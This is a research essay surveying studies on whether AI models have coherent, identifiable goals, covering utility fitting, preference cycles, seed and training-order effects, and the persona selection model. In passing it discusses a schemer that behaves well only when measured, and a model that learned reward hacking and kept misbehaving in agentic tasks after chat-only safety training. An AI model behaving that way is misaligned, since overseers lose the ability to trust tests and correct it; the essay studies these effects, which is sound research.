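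The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that larger models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for.

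### What the variance share leaves out

The forum essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never goes wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A rock counts as extremely coherent because it always does the same thing. The coding formula has the same problem, giving an incoherence score of 0.99 to a model that passes a test 99% of the time and 0 to one that never passes. A commenter adds that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

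One of the paper's authors replied that a rock has no score until someone specifies a target and a way to compare the rock's outcomes with it. The author also said that a tiny error made up mostly of variance would be good news, because a wrong goal in one run would be unlikely to return in the next. The writer of another reply, in the comments under the essay, conceded that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to separate the type of error from its frequency and to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still present the result about long tasks as the most robust.

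Another commenter considers that result trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are variance. But on any single test, a lower pass rate means a *lower* variance share, so the share can rise on long tasks only if a larger fraction of the failures comes from tests that the model sometimes passes. That didn't have to happen, and it is useful to know that so many failures on long tasks would go away on a second attempt.

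The result is much weaker evidence about goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has a large bias, but it probably just doesn't know the answer. A Boltzmann-rational chooser makes different choices from run to run but still has one stable ranking of its options. The measure also can't detect a schemer that behaves well whenever researchers are measuring it. According to the paper, a schemer would show up as bias because it consistently brings about an unintended outcome. That is right only if the measurements include the times when it does so.

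### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether language models' preferences form a ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

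They then fitted a utility function that gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and its own amount of noise, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict how often a model picks $x$ over $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined noise,

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

and took the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is more flexible than Boltzmann-rational choice and can reproduce the rates of 60%, 90% and 75% in the table.

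The fitted function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences also became rarer with size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

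The values fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from the forced choice. When they asked GPT-4o about the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its answers again produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

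This result shows that a forced choice can make an indifferent model appear to value one option more. It doesn't show that GPT-4o lacks a utility function, because indifference is a coherent preference. A model may also choose the neutral answer because it has learned that this is the polite thing to say, not because it is indifferent. Unequal numbers would help to separate these two explanations. If GPT-4o really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should choose to save one Japanese person over five Americans even with a neutral option available. If it valued all lives equally, it should save the five Americans.

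Khan and colleagues found the same fragility elsewhere. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters, and asking them for reasons before the rating caused large shifts on some cultural dimensions.

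A ranking can also fit a model's choices well and have no effect on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In 51.2% of comparisons, judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the entry written for an outcome that the model ranked highly, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

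The models could have written better. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also responded somewhat to consequences, since promising to fund something harmful made their writing worse. So the utility function accurately summarised which outcomes the models chose in a questionnaire, but an observer who treated it as their goal would have wrongly predicted how hard they worked for those outcomes.

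### Does consistency still increase with capability?

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choices that they then had to act on. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it. More capable models made circular choices less often, with a correlation of -0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the rate of circular choices.

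Part of this trend reflects models choosing an option because it comes first or second. Without the models that had strong position biases, the correlation was -0.60. In a second experiment with professional tasks, the corresponding correlation was only -0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because, they argue, choices driven by position are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for a measure of overall consistency, but a model that stops favouring option A has not necessarily developed more definite values.

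Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test and found no such trend. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first to the second. A model passes a comparison if its rate of choosing the outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

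On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. They almost always recognised the better version when they compared two versions directly, so the failures didn't come from misunderstanding the order. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did better than the largest, and reasoning helped at every size:

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
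| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to pass nearly 100% of the time, which is too strict for a noisy one. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational chooser's true rates climb from 10% for the worst version to 90% for the best, in steps of 10 to 15 points. With 20 independent trials per version, random dips would make it fail more than half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by setting the models' sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness.

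A model that doesn't respond to the improvements can also pass the test easily, because a flat line never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but showed a statistically detectable upward trend in only 58.0% of comparisons. At least 22% of its comparisons passed without one. A flat line may be rational if even the worst version beats the alternative, but it is weak evidence of a finely graded ranking. The failures are more informative, especially how they vary by subject. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text.

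The newer evidence weakens the inference that a model with few circular choices has a single set of values that extends to new cases. It doesn't overturn the finding that more capable models make fewer circular choices.

### One ranking or several?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for circles in individual sets of choices rather than in averages. They asked five models, all with reasoning switched off, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as disloyalty and physical harm. Each model faced 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and the two orders in which a pair could appear.

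In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. This is much better than chance, since coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only 0.24% of the time. It may also be less far from the results of Mazeika and colleagues than it looks. Seven items contain 35 triples, and if each had an independent 1.5% chance of being circular, about 40% of sets would contain a circle. (Circles tend to cluster, so the real rate per triple is probably higher.)

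Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. A Boltzmann-rational chooser behaves as if it drew a ranking at random for each choice, so at most 13 sets can be exactly Boltzmann-rational. The strongest evidence against a single goal is that showing the same pairs in reverse changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

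These problems largely disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's answers over severity and order. Four of the five models then had consistent, nearly identical rankings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over order, so a good fit to their data doesn't show that a model follows the fitted ranking in any particular conversation.

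Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that several consistent rankings lie behind the models' inconsistent choices. They had seven openly available models choose between pairs of jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and people in a self-driving-car dilemma. They first found that one ranking with the same kind of noise on every item could not explain the answers, even with the wording and order held fixed. In the car dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

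The preferences in that example are circular, but the statistical test also rejects some choices that fit a single ranking. A model that chose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 75% of the time would fail the test, although its choices fit the more flexible function in *Utility Engineering*. The rejections alone therefore don't show how often the models' preferences were circular.

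Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture. The model follows ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and within that ranking it either chooses at random, with probability $\alpha_k$, or is Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right],$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score in ranking $k$. In most cases this predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemma and the isotopes. The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemma, in which it protected children and pregnant women, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five.

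Several rankings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values. Describing how DeepSeek-R1 compared the populations of American cities also took about three rankings, even though that question has a correct answer. Denver, which is actually 19th, came third in two of the rankings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". On moral questions, which have no agreed list of correct answers, such confusion is hard to tell apart from a real conflict of values.

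### Goals that depend on context

A model's preferences can also be consistent within each context without forming a single ranking across contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, an example of emergent misalignment. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out work with software tools.

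No ranking based on outcomes alone fits both halves of this behaviour. The obvious fix is to let utility depend on the context $c$ as well as the outcome $o$, replacing $U(o)$ with $U(o,c)$. The model can then have one ranking for chat and another for agentic work, much as adding the previous action to the state made the two-state task expressible.

The repair works, and it makes the case seem to confirm the formal models. Safety training that covers only chat constrains $U(o,\text{chat})$ and leaves $U(o,\text{agentic})$ open, which is the kind of ambiguity Friedl and colleagues describe. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training reduced the problem, as we would expect if the original training had left the agentic context unconstrained.

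But identifying $U(o,c)$ takes far more evidence. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of the context could matter, such as whether the model has tools or whether a person is watching, giving 1,024 possible contexts. If each may have its own ranking, we can't infer the ranking in one context from the other 1,023. $U(o,c)$ then becomes another version of the utility function that can't predict behaviour because it fits any behaviour.

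To make predictions, one has to restrict how context can change the ranking. The simplest restriction is that each feature has its own separate effect:

$$U(o,c) = U_0(o) + \sum_{j=1}^{10} c_j\,\Delta_j(o),$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if not. Eleven contexts are then enough to estimate everything, namely one with no features and one for each feature alone. The other 1,013 can test the restriction. If the function correctly predicts choices in combinations that nobody used to fit it, the model has something like a single goal that responds to context in a regular way. If it fails, the eleven rankings describe only the eleven contexts where someone measured them.

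Chawla and colleagues found inconsistent choices even under a fixed prompt, so a model's ranking may depend partly on context that isn't visible in the text. The ranking might be fixed at the start of each conversation, or it might shift from one choice to the next. Asking each question in a separate conversation can't distinguish these possibilities, but asking many questions in each conversation could. If the ranking is fixed at the start, choices should be more consistent within a conversation than between conversations.

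### An experiment that would settle it

The studies above each vary a few conditions and hold the rest fixed. A decisive experiment would give the same model the same choices in chat and in agentic work, in both orders and several wordings, and at the beginning and end of tasks lasting hours. The choices might cover a few dozen outcomes, including improved versions of some of them, and allow a neutral answer. Some choices should have real consequences for what the model does next, since Zhou and Ackerman found that questionnaire answers can fail to carry over.

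Researchers would fit a utility function to some of these conditions and use it to predict choices in the others, without first averaging across conditions. Repeated runs of a single condition would provide the benchmark, because the randomness in a model's choices limits how well any function can predict them. If one ranking came close to that benchmark in every condition, the model would have a single objective to identify, as the formal models assume. If only a function that included context came close, developers would have to test the contexts they care about or show that the effects of context combine predictably. If neither did, "which goal did it learn?" would have no good answer for that model, and developers would have to predict its behaviour some other way.

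## Does the order of training change the goal?

Even if a single ranking describes a network's choices well, another network trained on the same data may have a different ranking. Suppose developers train one network on task A and then task B, and a second network on B and then A. Let $F(A)$ be the set of objectives that fit good behaviour on A. If both networks end up doing well on both tasks, the objectives that fit are

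$$F(A) \cap F(B) = F(B) \cap F(A),$$

which is the same set in either order. An account that considers only this set gives no reason to expect the two networks to behave differently in new situations.

Gradient descent isn't symmetric in this way. If the networks start from the same weights and take one step of size $\eta$ on each task, their weights end up differing by approximately

$$\eta^2\,(H_B \nabla L_A - H_A \nabla L_B),$$

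where $\nabla L_A$ is the gradient for task A and $H_A$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. This difference is tiny for one step, but a training stage has a great many steps, over which the differences may add up or cancel. A network is path-dependent if it depends on the order and history of its training, beyond which data and rewards it saw in total. The algebra shows that the weights are path-dependent, but only experiments can show whether the goals are.

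### Luck and order

Two networks trained in the same order can also end up with different goals. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in each training run, such as the starting weights. To show that order changes the goal, an experiment has to distinguish the effect of order from the variation between seeds.

The variation can be large. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem, as if they had learned to go to the yellow thing. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents.

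In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated competently. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. When choosing between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. Much of what looked like a preference for colour over shape came from this arbitrary choice of channel, though it explained only about half of the variation between agents.

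Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody could afford to retrain a frontier model hundreds of times to look for such outliers.

Order matters if swapping the training stages changes the typical result. Seed variation doesn't show that it does, though it already makes a network's goal harder to predict from its training data.

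### 298 agents in a maze

Brown and Young studied this with agents that navigate 8-by-8 mazes. An agent sees the maze as an image. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for every other step. Each training stage lasts 3 million steps and keeps the same goal object. The 12 possible goal objects combine three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

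The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent further on every red or black goal. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in total, for the first analysis. For the second, they added 190 agents whose training mazes sometimes contained a distractor, an object that gives no reward, bringing the total to 298.

To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first. The tests used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal in training. Each agent attempted 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

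The agents in the first analysis had never had to choose between two objects, but most of their choices fitted a single ranking. Brown and Young fitted Boltzmann-rational scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. These agents come much closer to having one identifiable goal than many of the language models in the previous section, so they are a good test of where that goal comes from.

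Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colours did, and the cross had the most influence of any feature. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red objects, while one trained on a red diamond favoured red objects over diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

The first stage of training also had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same persistence.

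When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly, but valued crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Since the first agent already pursued red things, it could reach the red cross without learning much about crosses.

Blocking, an effect known from psychology, makes the order of training matter because the feature that comes first gets more of the credit. For example, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young compared agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders and found strong order effects when the goals shared a feature, and none when they did not.

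The effects of early training could persist without the order of training mattering. If each stage only added its own preferences to those already there, the first stage's effects would last, but swapping the stages would give the same result.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. The method replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change $w$.

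A vector $\phi$ describes each object, with a 1 for every feature the object has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. The object's value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the matrix $S$ controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. Values determine choices. The agent reaches a lone object with probability $\sigma(v)$, and picks object A over object B with probability $\sigma(v_A - v_B)$ when it reaches one of them.

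In each simulated stage, $w$ changes in whatever direction most increases

$$J = p + \tau h(p), \qquad p = \sigma(v).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal, and $h(p)$ is its entropy, which is highest when $p$ is one half. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets the strength of that term. The gradient of $J$ is

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^T\phi.$$

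It always points along $S^T\phi$, forwards or backwards, and becomes zero when $v = 1/\tau$. Training therefore moves $w$ in a straight line until the goal's value is $1/\tau$. The points where this holds form a hyperplane, $\phi \cdot Sw = 1/\tau$, and the line meets it at a right angle. The result is a projection, which means that $w$ moves to the nearest point on the hyperplane:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi.$$

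The numerator is the shortfall, the value that the goal still lacks when the stage begins. If an earlier stage has already taught the agent to value one of the goal's features, the shortfall is small and the agent learns little about the other features, so the method reproduces blocking.

An example with four features shows the effect. The features are, in order, red, cross, black and ring. Let $S$ be diagonal with entries 1, 2, 1 and 2, so that shapes have more influence than colours. Let $1/\tau = 5$, and start with $w = 0$.

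For the red cross, $S^T\phi = (1,2,0,0)$, which has a squared length of 5. The shortfall is also 5, so $w$ moves to $(1,2,0,0)$, and the feature values $Sw$ are $(1,4,0,0)$. For the black cross, $S^T\phi = (0,2,1,0)$. The agent already values crosses at 4, so the shortfall is only 1, and $w$ moves by a fifth of $(0,2,1,0)$ to $(1, 2.4, 0.2, 0)$. The table shows the final feature values for both orders, and for an agent that trains on both goals at once:

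| Training | Red | Cross | Black | Ring | Picks red ring over black ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 69% |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 31% |
| Both at once | 0.56 | 4.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 50% |

All three agents value both training goals at 5 or more, so they all do well in training. But when the first agent chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it values them at 1 and 0.2, and picks the red ring with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, about 69%. The second agent has the opposite preference. A list of the objectives that fit red crosses and black crosses would be the same for both agents.

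If the second goal is a black ring instead, the order has no effect. The two goals share no features, so the projections are at right angles and the feature values end up as 1, 4, 1 and 4 either way.

The round numbers in this example are made up, and $S$ is simpler than the matrix Brown and Young fitted, which also lets training on one feature affect another. The same calculation with their fitted matrix, $\tau$ and starting point gives 65% for the first order and 42% for the second. The effect is smaller, but it still changes which ring the agent usually picks.

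Alternating the stages would reduce the difference. In the simple example, after ten stages that alternate between the red cross and the black cross, the agent that started with red picks the red ring only 53% of the time. So the method predicts that order has a strong effect when training comes in long separate blocks and a weak effect when developers mix the tasks.

### How much does order explain?

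Brown and Young compared their method with two simpler versions, a memoryless one that uses only the last stage of training and an order-blind one that uses every stage but ignores their order. They measured how far each version's predicted choices were from the agents' real ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions.

| Version | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Correct about the preferred object |
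|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order-blind | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | n/a |

The memoryless version does much worse than the others, so the earlier stage matters. But the order-blind version achieves about 96% of the full method's improvement over the memoryless one. On these figures, predicting an agent's preferences requires knowing which goals it trained on, but knowing their order usually helps very little.

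There are two reasons not to dismiss order on this basis. First, the average includes many cases where order could hardly matter. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no shared feature and 8 had the same goal twice, so only 40 had the partial overlap that produces blocking. Many of the 276 tests also involved features that appeared in neither goal. Second, order mattered more in the hardest forecasting test, where the researchers fitted each version only to one-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage ones. In that test, the order-blind version captured about 79% of the improvement.

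A more serious weakness is that each agent had only one seed. Suppose the two orders lead to average choice rates of 65% and 42%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between seeds. (That spread is a guess, but the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained could differ by more.) A comparison of one run in each order would then rank the two orders wrongly about a fifth of the time.

Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. Their argument holds for averages over many agents. The design includes 16 pairs of goals that share one feature and appear in both orders, so the general finding about order doesn't depend on one lucky run. It is weaker for the individual agents that illustrate each effect. The design also leaves unclear how much of the method's remaining error comes from chance, which no method based on training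 history could predict.

The networks were also small and learned from scratch with one architecture and one training algorithm. The objects had a few distinct features that combined neatly. A language model's training stages may overlap in ways much harder to list.

### Order in language models

The closest equivalent in a language model comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a partly pretrained copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on ordinary web text and on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those replies. Some copies were trained on the safety text first and others last. Every copy then went through the same instruction training, which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training, which rewarded helpful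 answers.

Preference training wore away some of the refusals, and the order of the earlier text affected how many. The table shows the fall in the refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests, in percentage points:

| Requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The text and the amount of training were the same in both columns. The figures are averages over three seeds, which varied the later stages but not the pretraining.

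Lu and colleagues trained some models only on safety text and others only on web text in the last stretch of pretraining. After instruction training, the two groups scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and following instructions. Preference training then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web-text models and 24.0 points in the safety-text models. A test before preference training would have missed this difference. The difference also appeared when they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, which is unrelated to safety.

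The effect was larger when the last stretch made up more of the training. When that stretch was about 1% of the pretraining so far, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. At 0.1% it preserved 3.0 points, though results varied widely between seeds, and at about 0.01% it preserved roughly half a point.

Refusal is also a poor proxy for a goal. The safety-text models refused harmless requests more often too, so what survived was a broad tendency to refuse rather than a specific concern about harm. Still, this is good evidence that training on the same text in a different order can produce a model that responds differently to the same later training.

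In the maze, the first goal limited what the agent learned from the second, but in OLMo the most recent text had the greater effect. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of order in small language models trained on made-up profiles of people. Some profiles broke rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". For one group of models, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout. For the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total number of rule-breaking profiles. All the models then trained on profiles that followed the rules.

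Afterwards, both groups almost never broke the rules when they wrote freely. On prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the models that had started with mostly rule-following profiles broke it less often, even though they had seen the most rule-breaking just before the final stage. Each group had 20 seeds, so this difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

Bruijns and colleagues also found that the training mixture can change how much the outcome depends on the random seed. In another task, small networks had to work out from examples whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. With an even mixture of the two rules, 22 of 100 networks, each trained from a different seed, learned to do this on new strings, while the rest mostly memorised their training data. When one rule dominated early on, all 100 learned it. But that rule was also more common overall, so the result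 doesn't isolate the effect of order. In a follow-up with five seeds for each mixture, all the networks trained on a fixed uneven mixture also learned the task.

Language models also vary between seeds in more worrying ways. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code to look for emergent misalignment. Only two of the 12 showed it consistently across seeds. One run is therefore a weak basis for predicting what the same training will do to another copy. The number of models that were sensitive to the seed is unclear, though, because each of the other ten could have varied between seeds or never misbehaved at all.

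### Traces of earlier stages

Later training can hide the effects of an earlier stage without removing them. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code and then on examples of good behaviour. With more good examples, the model misbehaved less in standard tests, but even after the largest amount of good training, it still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the coding context of the first stage. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar difference between chat and agentic work.

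*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides another sign that earlier training leaves traces. The researchers trained models on film reviews with one sentiment, gave them different training, and then returned to the first kind of review. The models adapted faster the second time, and faster still when the first stage was longer.

Models may be able to tell which stage of training a piece of information came from. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on two datasets in sequence, then taught it to report which one a name came from. It was right 79.8% of the time for names it had not practised on, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper does not claim that models use this information in ordinary operation.

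These three studies show that earlier training has lasting effects, but none of them compares the same stages in both orders. An account that ignores order could therefore also explain their results, as it explains most of what happened in the maze.

Comparisons of post-training stages do find effects of order, but the effects are on capability. *SRFT* (2025) found that models reasoned better when fine-tuning on worked examples came before reinforcement learning than when it came after. Reinforcement learning seemed to leave models less able to learn from the examples. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models with the same accuracy could respond very differently to the next stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, puts the rewards that are easiest to exploit last. It describes its order as one that worked,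 "not one shown to be optimal".

### Evidence that the path matters less

Some experiments found little effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell between runs. They hoped to find a run that learned the advice equally well but led to less misbehaviour elsewhere. They found no meaningful example, and the apparent differences shrank as they collected more test answers. Every run used the same data, so this is evidence against strong dependence on the optimiser's route, but it doesn't test whether the order of training stages matters.

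Order also had little effect on most grammatical abilities in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026). Putting texts with varied verbs in a particular order improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but it didn't help the largest model tested, which had 410 million parameters. Another ordering reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

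Larger networks may be less sensitive to what they learn first. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers on random labels and then on real ones. Small networks remained worse than networks trained on real labels from the start, while sufficiently wide ones almost caught up. The wide networks relied less on the same internal units for both tasks, which left more room to learn the second.

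That pattern did not simply carry over to language models. At every size tested, from 100 million to a billion parameters, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models that had seen English throughout. Harwani and Zheng had increased the amount of data along with model size, so the larger models had no more spare capacity relative to their task. The models being compared also differed in how much English they saw, not just when they saw it. The results leave open whether frontier models behave more like the wide image classifiers or these language models.

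The results partly support Carlsmith's guess that the path of training matters, and the story of an ambitious early goal that survives later training. Preferences survived in the maze, as did misbehaviour in GPT-4o. But neither system was behaving well on purpose to protect a goal, and the OLMo experiment shows that later training can outweigh earlier training. I think persistence is well supported, and that training order plausibly affects the goals of large models, though this is largely untested.

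### A test at larger scale

A decisive experiment would be to train language models on the same stages in different orders, then test them in situations very different from all of those stages. The stages should reward partly overlapping aims, because the maze agents showed the effect with such aims. For example, one stage might reward short code that passes its tests, and another might reward short, accurate reports. The unfamiliar test tasks would then require the models to give up brevity, accuracy or passing a test.

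With the choice rates and the spread between seeds assumed earlier, about 12 runs in each order would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group of models should train on both stages mixed together, to show whether training in separate blocks causes the effect. The researchers would also have to check that all the models still do well on both stages. A model that has forgotten the first stage no longer fits all the training data, so a difference in its behaviour would not be evidence against an account based on which objectives fit that data.

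Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the effect shrinks with scale. If changing the order of training made no more difference than changing the random seed, developers could reasonably predict a model's goals from the total content of its training. If it made much more difference, they would also need to know the order of the stages, and evidence about one model's goals would apply only to models trained in a similar order.

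## Does pretraining settle what later training leaves open?

The maze agents and the CoinRun networks started from random weights, so the architecture, the inputs, the order of training or luck must have determined which of the equally rewarded goals they learned. Most formal models of goal identifiability also start with a learner that has no expectations about which objectives are likely.

A language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict a vast amount of text by and about people before reward training begins. This gives it strong expectations about how different kinds of people act. It learns, for example, that a character who lies on one page of a novel will probably lie on another. If two goals fit the post-training data equally well, these expectations could heavily favour one of them. The pretraining prior is a pretrained model's tendency to adopt some patterns of behaviour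 more readily than others. People who accept that this prior matters still disagree about how far its influence extends and whether it favours the behaviour developers want.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues give the fullest statement of this idea, which they call the persona selection model. A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model has learned to simulate from its training text. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what David wants. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", who replies to users.

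Each training example then acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response that training reinforces, the update is

$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, \text{persona})\,P(\text{persona}).$$

One multiplies each persona's prior probability by its chance of giving that response, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

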